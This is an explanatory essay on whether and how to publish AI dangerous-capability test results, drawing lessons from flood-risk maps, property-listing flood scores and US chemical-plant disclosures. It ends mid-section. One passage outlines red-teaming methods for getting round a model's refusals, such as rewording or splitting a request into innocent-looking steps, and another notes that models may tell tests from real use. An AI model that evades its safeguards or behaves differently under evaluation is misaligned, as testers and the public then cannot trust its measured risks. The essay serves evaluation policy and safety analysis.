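# Publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests of AI, and what public risk maps teach about it

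## What dangerous-capability tests measure and what it means to publish them

A dangerous-capability evaluation, or capability test, tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the most advanced AI models run these tests, and so do government institutes and independent testing organisations. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards (measures to stop the model from giving dangerous help). In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

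Developers usually publish some of their test results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes a model's abilities and safety tests and tends to be released with the model. People disagree about how much these reports should contain. Specialists want technical disclosure, meaning enough detail to check or repeat a result. Everyone else needs lay risk communication, meaning an account of the danger that they can understand and act on. A report that serves specialists well can be useless to everyone else. It can also do harm, because a few readers may want to use the dangerous ability it describes.

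### The main kinds of test

Suppose, to keep the example harmless, that the worrying ability is bicycle repair. The simplest test is a question set, or benchmark, in which testers write 100 questions about gears and brakes and count the model's correct answers. Say the model gets 83 right. Another 100 questions of the same sort would probably have given a different score. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 3.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of government AI testers on the website of Canada's industry ministry, ISED, uses the same numbers and gives the interval as 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right may be no better at bicycle repair.

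In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries. For example, if a developer has told a model to refuse all talk of bicycles, the testers try to get brake advice out of it, perhaps by rewording the request or splitting it into small steps that look innocent. One success proves that the restriction can be bypassed, but even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't be, because the next person may be more patient.

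An uplift study compares people who have AI help with people who do not. For example, two groups with no repair experience might get the same broken bicycles and the same internet connection, with only one group also getting the model. The difference in the number of bicycles repaired is the uplift. Such a study measures practical help more directly than a question set does, but it is slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 without. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled analysis put the benefit at about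 1.4-fold on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. This small effect may no longer hold, because the models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are far weaker than today's. Even so, the trial suggests that written tests can be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in practice, since leading models had already outscored experts on written biology tests.

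A cyber range is an isolated imitation of an organisation's computer network. Testers have a model attack it and record how far in the model gets, which measures what it can do by itself rather than how well it advises. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a set of these ranges on which leading systems already complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, and argues for keeping them open so that other researchers can reproduce the results.

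The result of any of these tests depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. A test measures the ability itself if they were off, and what a user can get past them if they were on. A model that refuses every question scores zero, whatever its ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses capability tests to establish whether safeguards are necessary and red-teaming to establish whether they are good enough. Both results are worth having, because users do find ways round safeguards, and anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can remove them even more easily. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, warns that developers who give only the safeguards-on result make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds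 a way round them. Giving only the safeguards-off result is also misleading, because it overstates what the product on sale will do for an ordinary user.

### Why a score is not a risk

Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as if they were one word, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. People who work on disasters keep them apart. In the terminology of the United Nations, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the situation of the people, buildings and other assets that lie in its way. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them more susceptible to it. Disaster risk is then the potential loss over a given period, worked out as a probability:

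risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity)

where capacity stands for the means of coping. A river that floods an empty meadow every spring is a serious hazard and almost no risk. Put a hospital in the meadow and there is exposure, fill the ground floor with patients who cannot walk and there is vulnerability, and a rehearsed evacuation with boats brings the risk down again though the river has not changed.

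A capability score mostly measures the first term. It may show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but not how many such networks an attacker can reach, how badly a break-in would hurt the people who depend on them, or how fast the defenders would notice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that capability tests examine what models can do and do not directly measure risk. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded at rates between 41% and 100%, depending on the scenario, on simulated networks that nobody was defending. Once AI defenders were active, the range fell to between 0% and 55%.

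A test score is an incomplete description even of a hazard. The United Nations characterises each hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability. A test score gives something like intensity but not frequency, which depends on how many people want to do harm and would choose the tested AI to do it.

The score can also be too high or too low. Pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do, because someone else may draw out more. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test could miss an ability altogether. A reader who sees only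 the score cannot tell which error is larger in a given case.

Unlike a map, which does not alter the river it shows, a published account of what an AI system can do may alter what people try to do with it. Much of the argument over publication comes from this difference.

### What a tester can publish or hold back

"Publishing the results" sounds like a single act. It is at least seven, and a developer can decide on each of them separately.

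| Item | In the bicycle example | What outsiders cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | "We tested for bicycle repair in May" | Whether anyone looked |
| The criteria | "Above 60%, we add safeguards" | Whether the bar moved after the result came in |
| The method | Model version, safeguards on or off, tools, number of attempts, who marked the answers | Whether the score means what it appears to mean |
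| The test items | The 100 questions and their answers | Whether the questions have much to do with repairing bicycles |
| The score | 83%, interval 74% to 89% | How well the model did |
| The interpretation | "It knows what a mechanic knows but cannot guide a beginner" | What the testers conclude, and how firmly |
| The decision | "We released it and blocked bicycle advice" | Whether the test made any difference |

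Some forms of disclosure tell readers little on their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels at which outside evaluators who work inside an AI company might report: nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, and a detailed report. It warns that the statement alone could create a false sense of security if people take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are sound. A summary is better, but readers still cannot weigh the evidence behind it.

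Criteria for interpreting a test result take little effort to publish and help readers a lot, provided testers set them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an example passage in which testers record a threshold of 60% in advance, based on the score of science undergraduates. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has it, because a multiple-choice test is easier than laboratory work. Without these criteria, a reader would probably treat 55% and 65% as much the same result.

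A compromise between publishing the test items and withholding them is to print one example, black out the dangerous parts and say whether the example is typical. Redaction is also an obvious way to hide bad news. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive material but never a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and would have the evaluators say whether the missing parts matter to the conclusions.

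*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored from 0 to 2 how fully 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 covered various topics. What the evaluators tested averaged 1.25, and how they tested it averaged 1.15. The reports were thinnest on the things a sceptical reader would ask about first. The testers' access and resources averaged 0.35, and how the developer chose and paid them averaged 0.15.

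### The case for publishing

Outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss, and insiders have an interest in good results. AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", as Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put it in *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in Transformer. A government institute or a vetted specialist can check results in private, but a small circle may be slow to find an error. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their findings contradicted the original ones, including on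 the antitoxins.

Publishing results also helps hold companies accountable. Companies have promised to take certain precautions when their models reach particular levels of ability, and outsiders need to see the results to tell whether they keep those promises. But a company that must publish bad news has a reason not to look for it. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may be more willing to let outside evaluators in if nothing becomes public, but still recommend detailed reports at least every quarter.

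McCaslin and colleagues add that published results give everyone else time to build defences or adapt in other ways before an ability becomes common, but attackers get the same notice. Where a particular group has to act first, it may be better to tell that group first. Security researchers do this under coordinated disclosure, reporting a software flaw to the product's maker and going public later, usually by a deadline. This depends on someone being responsible for fixing the problem, and nobody has that role when the problem is that AI systems in general are getting better at hacking.

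The scientific argument for publishing is perhaps the hardest to dismiss. Dangerous-capability testing is a young field with known weaknesses, and it will improve faster if researchers can repeat and criticise each other's work. Clinical trials improved partly through common reporting standards. However, releasing a test in full can ruin it, for a reason that does not apply to medicine.

### The case for withholding

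That reason is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions and answers may end up in the training data, and a later model may then score well because it was trained on them. ISED recommends withholding part of every test set, and notes that evaluators still disagree about how much. Contamination justifies withholding only the test items, not the information in the other six rows of the table.

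The more serious worry is about attackers. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. So can a general idea, because an imitator who learns that something is possible also learns that the effort may succeed. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a potent danger raises the risk, even though the facts are already public, because an attacker with countless options now knows which to try. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

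For capability tests, this argument weighs most heavily against publishing the test items. Questions and model answers about weapons are themselves dangerous information, and a record of how red-teamers got round a model's safeguards is close to an instruction manual. A score is less dangerous, though it may still show an attacker which tool to use. Researchers who publish such scores have openly acknowledged the problem. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, names attention hazard as a risk of its own publication, leaves out one sensitive prompt, and judges that the benefits outweigh the risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) defends publishing aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing danger from the people who must respond to it. These judgements are reasonable, but the researchers were judging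 their own papers, and biology rewards people for publishing.

Trying to keep a result secret can also backfire. Bostrom observes that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea draws attention to its value, and Lewis and colleagues think a public quarrel over whether to release something may be worse than quietly releasing it or quietly withholding it. They advise asking who could use the information. If the only plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know it already, and sharing it helps defenders more than attackers. But if there are many unskilled attackers, even an easily found fact may give them a step they could not have taken alone. The same score could therefore be safe to publish for one kind of danger and unwise to publish for another.

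Commercial secrecy is a more ordinary motive for withholding information. A detailed method may show rivals or hostile states how a company gets the most out of its models, which is a fair reason to withhold some of the method. It is little reason to withhold the score or the decision. Because a developer could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result, someone else ought to check the claim.

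The last concern is that publishing results will cause needless alarm. A lay reader who learns that a model scored 83% on a "bioweapons test" may take that to mean something like an 83% chance of an attack. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can provoke reactions that a dry one would not. But without published results, people are left with rumour and marketing, and McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need thorough documentation to avoid too much caution as well as too little. Only experiments on readers can show how far better wording would prevent the misreading.

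### Who needs what

Most of these disputes ease when different readers get different information, an arrangement known as tiered disclosure. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, and from the developers, who need the full findings to repair their models. The AI industry has also drawn up its own tiers. Outside evaluators fall in the middle, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades the access a company might give them from minimal to comprehensive. Greater access helps them verify the company's claims but also increases the amount of information that could leak.

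Defenders, such as hospital planners, network operators and software makers, are one of two groups that fit badly into such schemes. They have little use for a test's scoring rubric, but they need to know what kind of attack has become easier, roughly how soon to expect it, and what to fix first. There are too many defenders to vet them all, and many are too important to be given only the public summary.

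The other is the public. Staufer and colleagues ask for summaries and clear definitions for non-technical readers. The United Nations asks more of early warnings of disasters, which should come from an official source, be timely and accurate, state the likelihood and the impact, and give people something they can act on. Even when a developer reports it honestly, a score of 83% on a test of hacking skill doesn't state the likelihood of harm or give a household anything to act on.

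## Flood maps: what the public takes from a map of danger

Governments have published flood maps for decades, and attackers gain nothing from reading them. The main argument for withholding the results of capability tests, that they could help attackers, therefore doesn't apply here, though it may apply to other public maps, such as those of American chemical plants. The remaining questions are whether readers understand the danger and what happens when they act on it. Flood maps should be easy to use, because they give the likelihood of flooding in a particular place, and a household can respond by buying insurance, moving the fuse box upstairs or choosing another house. If readers go wrong even with these advantages, they are unlikely to do well with a bare test score.

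### From a water level to a coloured zone

A flood map starts with a probability, such as 1% a year. For a river, hydrologists take the highest flow a gauge recorded in each past year, fit a curve to those peaks, and use it to estimate the flow that the river has a 1% chance of reaching in any one year. Few gauges have a century of records, so hydrologists usually have to extend the curve beyond the data. A hydraulic model converts the flow into water levels along the valley, and software then subtracts the ground height from the water level in each cell of the map. If the water would reach 14.0 metres above sea level and a garden lies at 13.6, the map shows the garden in blue, under 0.4 metres of water. A garden at 14.1 metres stays white, and the edge of the flood zone runs between the two.

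Coastal maps can be simpler. In *On framing flood risk communications through maps*, Yousaf, Seenath and Speight (2025) mapped a New Jersey town by marking all the ground below each of four heights between 1.25 and 2 metres, then removing low areas the sea could not reach. Their map only had to be plausible, because it was for an experiment. Mappers who need a correct map have to cope with short records, streams without gauges, old ground surveys and a changing climate. The finished map shows none of these difficulties, because the flood boundary is drawn as a line of the same thickness everywhere.

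The European Union's Floods Directive of 2007 made flood maps compulsory. *Evaluation of flood hazard maps in print and web mapping services* (Hagemeier-Klose and Wagner, 2009) reports that member states had until 2011 to work out which areas needed maps and until 2013 to draw the maps. Hazard maps must cover floods of high probability, floods of medium probability, and rare or extreme floods. Risk maps must show the harm that particular floods could do. Management plans follow from the maps, and the public must have access to all of this.

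The public mostly gets hazard maps, which show where the water would go but not whom or what it would hurt. *Recommendations for the user-specific enhancement of flood maps* (Meyer, Kuhlicke and colleagues, 2012) looked at five European regions and found settled standards for mapping hazard but very few maps of damage or risk. Even the directive's risk maps each cover a single flood, whereas a risk map in the strict sense would combine every possible flood into an average yearly loss. England's national map has "risk" in its name, but it is a hazard map because it shows the probability of flooding and not the consequences.

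### What a 100-year flood is

Many of these maps rest on the "100-year flood", which is the flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If the yearly chance is p, and one year's weather has no bearing on the next, then

chance of at least one flood in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one during the 30 years of a typical American mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over a century, the chance is 63%. More than a third of centuries would therefore pass without a 100-year flood, and about a quarter would have two or more.

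The same calculation helps with the categories on England's map. Yousaf and colleagues list the yearly chances that define each category, and the formula gives the values in the last column.

| Category | Chance in any one year | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| High | above 3.3% | above 63% |
| Medium | 1% to 3.3% | 26% to 63% |
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 3% to 26% |
| Very low | below 0.1% | below 3% |

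A house at the top of the "low" category has a one-in-four chance of flooding during a 30-year loan. Few people would call that risk low if they considered the whole loan period instead of a single year. The formula assumes that p stays fixed, so the figures in the last column are too small if floods become more frequent.

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but the phrase can sound like a schedule. A family whose house flooded last spring may conclude that the next flood is due in 99 years, when the chance this year is still 1%. That 1% is also the chance for a single river. Among 100 rivers that flood independently, there is a 63% chance each year that at least one will have a 100-year flood, so frequent news of such floods doesn't necessarily mean that hydrologists miscalculated.

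*Effects of flood risk visualization format on house purchasing decisions* (Dobson, Miles-Wilson and colleagues, 2018) recounts a 2007 study by Bell and Tobin, who described the same flood to people in four ways: as a "100-year flood", as a 1% chance in any year, as a 26% chance in 30 years, and on a map. The 1% version conveyed the uncertainty better than the "100-year" version, but it did worse at making people concerned or willing to protect themselves. A publisher might therefore choose different words for the same fact depending on whether it wants readers to understand or to act. Bell and Tobin also point out that officials adopted the 100-year standard to make administration efficient, not to communicate risk.

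Readers may want to know a flood's depth more than its frequency. When Bell and Tobin asked people which aspect of flooding concerned them most, 49% chose depth, 42% chose depth and frequency together, and nobody chose frequency alone. Descriptions such as "up to the doorstep" made people more aware of the danger. Hagemeier-Klose and Wagner found that users understand levels on a local river gauge more easily than return periods such as "100-year flood."

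People who know something about floods also have this difficulty. For *Effective flood risk visualisation*, Percival, Gaterell and Hutchinson (2020) held workshops in Britain with 61 flood managers, emergency staff and students, academics and members of local flood groups. Participants found return periods and the planning labels "Flood Zone 1", "2" and "3" especially confusing.

### Why the far side of the line looks safe

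Suppose one house has a 1.1% yearly chance of flooding and its neighbour has a 0.9% chance. Over 30 years their chances are about 28% and 24%, a difference too small to measure reliably with any flood model. Yet a map of the 100-year flood puts only the first house in the flood zone.

The law then widens the gap. Germany bans building in the zone. In the United States, where the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the official maps, federal insurance requirements and building standards apply only inside the zone. A resident who sees that no such rules apply to the house next door may reasonably, but wrongly, infer that the authorities consider it safe.

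Judging by house prices, buyers seem to take flood-zone boundaries seriously. LaHue (2022), in *Analyzing the impact of changes in flood risk on housing value*, studied sales of single-family homes in Miami-Dade County from 1995 to 2019 and found that homes newly mapped into a flood zone lost 14.7% of their sale price on average. Some of that loss presumably reflects the cost of insurance rather than fear of flooding. An article in Architecture and Design reports that in Australia, houses in 1-in-500-year zones sell at a 4.4% discount and houses in 1-in-1,000-year zones at none, though the flood that devastated the town of Lismore in 2022 was roughly a 1-in-1,000-year event.

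Flood maps with several risk categories, as in England, are better than maps with a single line, but places just either side of a category boundary still face similar risks. Thresholds for AI capability tests have the same defect. If a developer adds safeguards above a score of 60%, a model that scores 59% is not meaningfully safer than one that scores 61%, and a reader who learns only which side of the threshold a model fell on cannot know that the result was close.

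### Testing maps on readers

Dobson and colleagues wanted to know whether a map is the right format for flood information. They recruited 18 people in and around Bristol who had bought a home or were looking for one. Each person was shown pairs of house advertisements and chose which house to buy 108 times. The flood information appeared as the official English map, a table resembling an energy-efficiency label, or a drawing of a house with water against it. A choice counted as correct if the person chose the house with the lower flood risk.

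People chose well with every format, but least well with the map. The odds of a correct choice were 1.7 times as high with the drawing as with the map (95% interval 1.04 to 2.81), and 2.1 times as high with the table (1.24 to 3.48). Someone who picks the safer house 80% of the time with the map would pick it about 89% of the time with the table. Several participants complained that the map's blues were hard to tell apart, or that a house ringed by dark blue looked more dangerous than it was.

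This study is small, and its authors call it exploratory. The comparison is also not quite fair to maps, because the table and the drawing gave flood depth as well as frequency, while the official map gave no depths. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the extra information, and Bell and Tobin's results suggest that the extra information matters a good deal.

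Maps did better in a much larger study of flood warnings. For *Seeing the hazard*, 1,280 people read warning messages with either a symbol or a map and estimated how big the flood would be. The maps brought their estimates closest to the size the researchers had in mind. Readers judged extreme floods well and medium ones less clearly. These results don't really contradict those from Bristol, because the tasks differ. A map quickly shows someone reading a warning where the water is going and how bad it will be, but a buyer has to find one fact about one address on a map of the whole district.

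Maps designed on expert advice still need to be tested. *Does updating natural hazard maps to reflect best practices increase viewer comprehension* reports an experiment in which researchers rebuilt an interactive hazard map according to recommendations in the literature. They compared it with the existing version on 75 university students, and the new map did not produce significantly better comprehension. The old map may already have been better than most, as the researchers suggest, and 75 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Still, anyone who had followed the recommendations without testing the result would have assumed an improvement that the data do not show. Students who scored higher on a test of spatial ability understood the maps better, but students' own ratings of their spatial ability did not predict comprehension.

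Sensible advice about map colours can fail in practice. Hagemeier-Klose and Wagner recommended blue for water depth because people associate blue with water, and Percival's workshop participants also liked it. *Enhancing Risk Perception and Information Communication* (2026) tested the use of blue in Taiwan. The study began with an online survey that drew 776 answers, including 269 comments that rainfall terms or categories were unclear. Thirty people then tried the official flood map, which got an F for usability. For the main experiment, the researchers built four new versions and gave each to ten people who had never used a flood map. Users set the rainfall with either a slider or a drop-down menu, and the maps showed depth either in shades of blue or in colours running from blue to red.

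The slider cut the time people needed to complete one task from about 25 seconds to 13. Nine of the 40 people misinterpreted the map, five of whom thought the blue shading showed the amount of rain instead of the depth of the flood. Comprehension scores were higher with the blue-to-red scale than with the blue one, although the researchers did not test that difference for significance. People's sense of the risk also rose more with the blue-to-red scale.

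The Taiwanese researchers treat this heightened sense of risk as an improvement and recommend warning colours so that citizens do not underestimate danger. It might be an improvement, but they measured only how worried people became. They did not measure whether that worry matched the probability of a flood, so a map that exaggerated the danger would also have scored well.

Yousaf and colleagues looked for the opposite error. They asked 200 people in Britain and 200 in Pakistan to imagine buying a home in an unnamed New Jersey town and to say what they would pay at four spots, from the seafront to well inland. Each country's participants were split into five groups of 40. One group saw a plain map, and the other four saw the same flood information, each in a different form: the English shades of blue, blue with a stated level of confidence, shades of red, or a table.

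The share of British participants who named the seafront as the worst place to live rose from 10% with the plain map to 70% with the table. Flood information generally lowered people's offers, even for places at very low risk. The clearest exceptions were for the spot farthest inland, where the table raised the average offer in both countries. About four in five participants said the information was easy to interpret, and nearly as many trusted it, so if they were overreacting, it was not because they found the map confusing.

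They may have been overreacting, but this is less certain than the paper implies. People who saw the plain map may not have thought about floods. Those who saw the zones learned that parts of the town could flood, and even a house that stays dry is worth less if the road to it floods. They were also naming prices for an imaginary purchase, so a wrong price would lose them no money.

In the conference presentation *Flood risk mapping practice must change to support fair and informed decisions* (2026), Avidesh Seenath, a member of the same team, argues from this work that flood maps change behaviour as well as inform, so agencies should have to test them on users before release. The case for testing is good. Hydrologists check the water level against past floods, but usually nobody checks what readers conclude from the map. Testing is also inexpensive, since forty people per version is enough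 to catch a legend that readers take for rainfall. A developer could test the public summary of a model report in the same way.

It is much harder to decide what should count as success in such a test. The Bristol researchers rewarded choosing the safer house, while the Taiwanese researchers welcomed more worry. Seenath wants people to react in proportion to the actual probability. This is the most defensible aim, but it requires someone to say how much less a house with a 0.1% yearly risk is worth. The presentation also calls for clearer limits on disclosure through maps, but that does not follow from its call for testing. A map that fails a test may need a table beside it or a sentence on what to do, and removing the map would leave people to guess.

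The choice of test readers also matters, because a map that satisfies specialists may not work for residents. Meyer and colleagues ran workshops, interviews and eye-tracking sessions across their five regions, but only the English work centred on local residents, while the rest involved mainly professionals. Planners could handle dense maps and technical probabilities and usually had time to study them. Residents often could not follow the technical language, and earlier research had found that some disputed the map or denied the danger.

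### Flood scores on house listings

The best evidence of how people respond to published risk information comes from an American experiment with real home buyers. First Street, then a non-profit and now a company, models the flood risk of individual homes across the United States. Its Flood Factor score runs from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme) and combines the likelihood and severity of flooding over 30 years. The model covers heavy rain, rivers, tides and storm surge, and accounts for expected climate change. FEMA's maps are based on present conditions and leave out flooding from rain. First Street counts about 1.7 times as many properties with a 1% yearly flood risk as FEMA's zones contain.

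From October 2020 to January 2021, Redfin, a property website and brokerage, tested the effect of showing these scores to some of its users. It randomly assigned 17.5 million users to see the scores or not, without telling them they were in an experiment. The treatment group saw a home's score and its chance of flooding over 30 years about two-thirds of the way down the page, but could not filter searches by score. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results.

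After two months, people who had been looking at risky homes were viewing homes with 12% less flood risk than those viewed by the comparison group, and the homes they made offers on had flood scores about 57% lower. The information hardly affected the searches of people already looking at safer homes. It did not significantly change how many people toured a home or made an offer, so the scores seem to have steered buyers toward safer homes without discouraging them from buying. Buyers in Republican and Democratic counties reacted alike.

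The scores also affected home prices. Chance determined how many of a home's viewers saw its score, so the researchers could compare homes whose Redfin viewers had all seen it with homes where none had. When all had seen it, prices were $7,000, or 1.7%, lower for high-risk homes and about $4,000 higher for less risky ones. Redfin users in the experiment made up only 8% of the market, so the researchers also scaled the effect linearly to the whole market, which gives a fall of about 21%, or $85,000, for high-risk homes.

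That larger number is doubtful, because nobody observed it and there is no strong reason to think the effect is linear. The paper calls it roughly in line with FEMA's average flood cost of $66,000, but that is the average cost when a flood happens. A house with a 1% yearly risk can expect 0.3 floods in 30 years, or about $20,000 of damage at that average. Some high-scoring homes face a much higher risk, so a large discount could be right for them, but the comparison doesn't show that it is.

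The experiment has other limits. Its lead author is Redfin's chief economist, though the other three received no money from Redfin or First Street for the work. More importantly, it shows that buyers respond to scores but not that they understand them, and they would presumably have responded much the same way to a wrong score.

A later study, *The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure*, looked for price changes at the cut-offs between First Street's categories, using more than 25 million home sales from 2016 to 2024. Homes just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same modelled risk, so a price gap that opens there after disclosure suggests that buyers are responding to the label, much as they respond to the line on a map. The study found that prices changed significantly, especially on the coasts. It also found that as risky homes became cheaper, they attracted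 buyers with little money, who can least afford the damage.

Not everyone who sees a risk avoids it. *Buyers Aren't Necessarily Avoiding High Climate Risk Homes* (Meenan, 2026) describes a Realtor.com report that found some buyers put the upfront cost first. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), Fairweather said that climate risk is hard to see in broad price trends and shows up only at a very local level.

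### The fight over Zillow's scores

Zillow, a rival property site, added First Street's scores for floods, fire, wind, heat and air quality in September 2024. It removed them from more than a million listings in November 2025, after estate agents complained that the scores were losing them sales (De Chant, 2025, *Zillow drops climate risk scores after agents complained of lost sales*). Some owners had also objected to their ratings and found no way to challenge them (Brown, 2025, *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*). The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies Zillow with listings, had questioned the accuracy of the flood model. Its chief executive, Art Carter, told a newspaper that showing a specific home's probability of flooding can greatly affect how desirable the home seems (repeated in Business Insurance, *Zestimates no longer flooded with climate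 data*).

Zillow's own explanation to RISMedia (2025) was that it was adapting to the varying requirements of listing services. It added that buyers could still follow a link to First Street's site. The California service said it had made no new rule on the matter, according to Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025).

Carter's objection is weak as it stands, because a flood probability ought to affect how desirable a house is. The serious objection is that the scores may be wrong for individual homes. A model can predict roughly how many homes in a city will flood and still misidentify which ones. A 2024 study of Los Angeles, summarised in Diario Las Américas' *Florida demanda a First Street sus puntajes engañosos de riesgo climático*, found only 24% agreement between First Street's model and another on which properties were exposed. At least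 one of the models must have been wrong about many addresses. Yet Fairweather and colleagues note that the public sees First Street's scores without confidence intervals.

Nebraska and Florida both sued First Street in 2026. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint*, the more careful of the two, accepts that predictive models contain errors and does not ask for perfect accuracy. It alleges that First Street presents speculative scores as fact, leaves out some of the measures that owners take to protect their homes, puts important detail behind a paywall, and refuses as a rule to change a score when an owner disputes it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

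Florida relies more on the conflict with official maps. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is running for election, complains that First Street rates some homes as major flood risks when FEMA puts them in its lowest category. Diario Las Américas gives the example of a house in Oldsmar that scores 7 out of 10 with First Street. But a home can face little risk from today's rivers and coasts and still face substantial risk from heavy rain over the next 30 years. The disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that First Street is wrong, and a buyer who knew only FEMA's rating could be misled.

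The two sides also disagree about how the scores affect sales. Zillow looked at homes listed in June 2024 and found that 52% of those with high flood risk sold, against 71% of those with low risk. The scores may not explain the gap, because those homes went on the market three months before Zillow displayed any. Buyers could have seen scores on other sites, but they could also have noticed a nearby river or balked at the price of insurance.

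Matthew Kahn, who co-wrote the Redfin study, thinks buyers are better off with imperfect scores than with none. According to USC Dornsife, he argues that better-informed buyers give sellers a reason to protect their homes against flood and fire. This is a good argument, but it depends on a home's score improving when the owner protects it. If Nebraska's allegations are correct, an owner who pays for flood protection may keep the same bad score, which would remove the incentive.

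Much of the dispute is about who is harmed when a score is wrong. A buyer comparing ten houses benefits from rough scores as long as they are right more often than chance, because the errors partly cancel out. A seller has only one house, so no other scores offset an error. This is a reason to give sellers a way to correct mistakes, but a poor reason to remove the scores from listings, particularly since buyers would then lack information that insurers still have. Business Report's *How climate risk scores are causing friction in the US housing market* points out that insurers already use similar models to set premiums.

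A fairer listing would show a range instead of a single number, put FEMA's rating beside it with a sentence on why they differ, and let owners submit evidence about their own houses. Readers may or may not use a range well, a question that comes up again with the British hacking test. Florida prefers a cruder remedy. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier* (2026), the state wants First Street to warn readers that its reports involve judgement and uncertainty, and that other reputable sources may disagree with them. The same warning on every score would not help a buyer tell which scores are reliable.

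Business Report adds that Redfin and Realtor.com have kept the scores but now let sellers opt out or limit what appears. This is probably the worst of the compromises. Owners with bad scores are the most likely to opt out, so the remaining scores will make the housing on offer look safer than it is, and buyers may not realise that a score is missing because the seller chose to hide it. A developer that sees its capability test results before deciding which to publish is similarly tempted to withhold the bad ones.

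## US chemical plants: worst-case maps that attackers could read too

Thousands of American plants that handle dangerous chemicals have to estimate how far a disastrous leak could reach and how many people live within that distance. Like flood maps, these estimates can help a family choose a house or a town plan an evacuation, but they could also help an attacker choose a target. Since the late 1990s, the US government has tried to tell residents about the danger without giving attackers a list of the worst places, and it has changed its approach several times.

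### The duty to report

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people and injured more than 100,000. The next year a leak in Institute, West Virginia, sent 134 people to the hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law under which communities form local emergency planning committees and plants tell those committees what hazardous chemicals they hold. The law also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which certain plants report their toxic emissions every year, but it did not require plants to prevent accidents.

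In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require plants with large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to write risk management plans. Each plan had to cover the possible effects of a worst-case release, past accidents, and how the plant would prevent and respond to accidents. The plans had to be available to the public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled the details in 1996, the first plans were due in 1999, and about 15,000 plants filed one.

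EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains why publication mattered so much to the agency. EPA relied partly on publicity instead of ordering specific new safety measures. It expected plants to do more to prevent accidents if their neighbours knew what an accident could do. Many plants already followed other safety rules, so the worst-case estimate and the public plan might be their only significant new requirements. Restricting access to the plans would therefore weaken the regulation as well as leave residents less informed.

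### A circle around the plant

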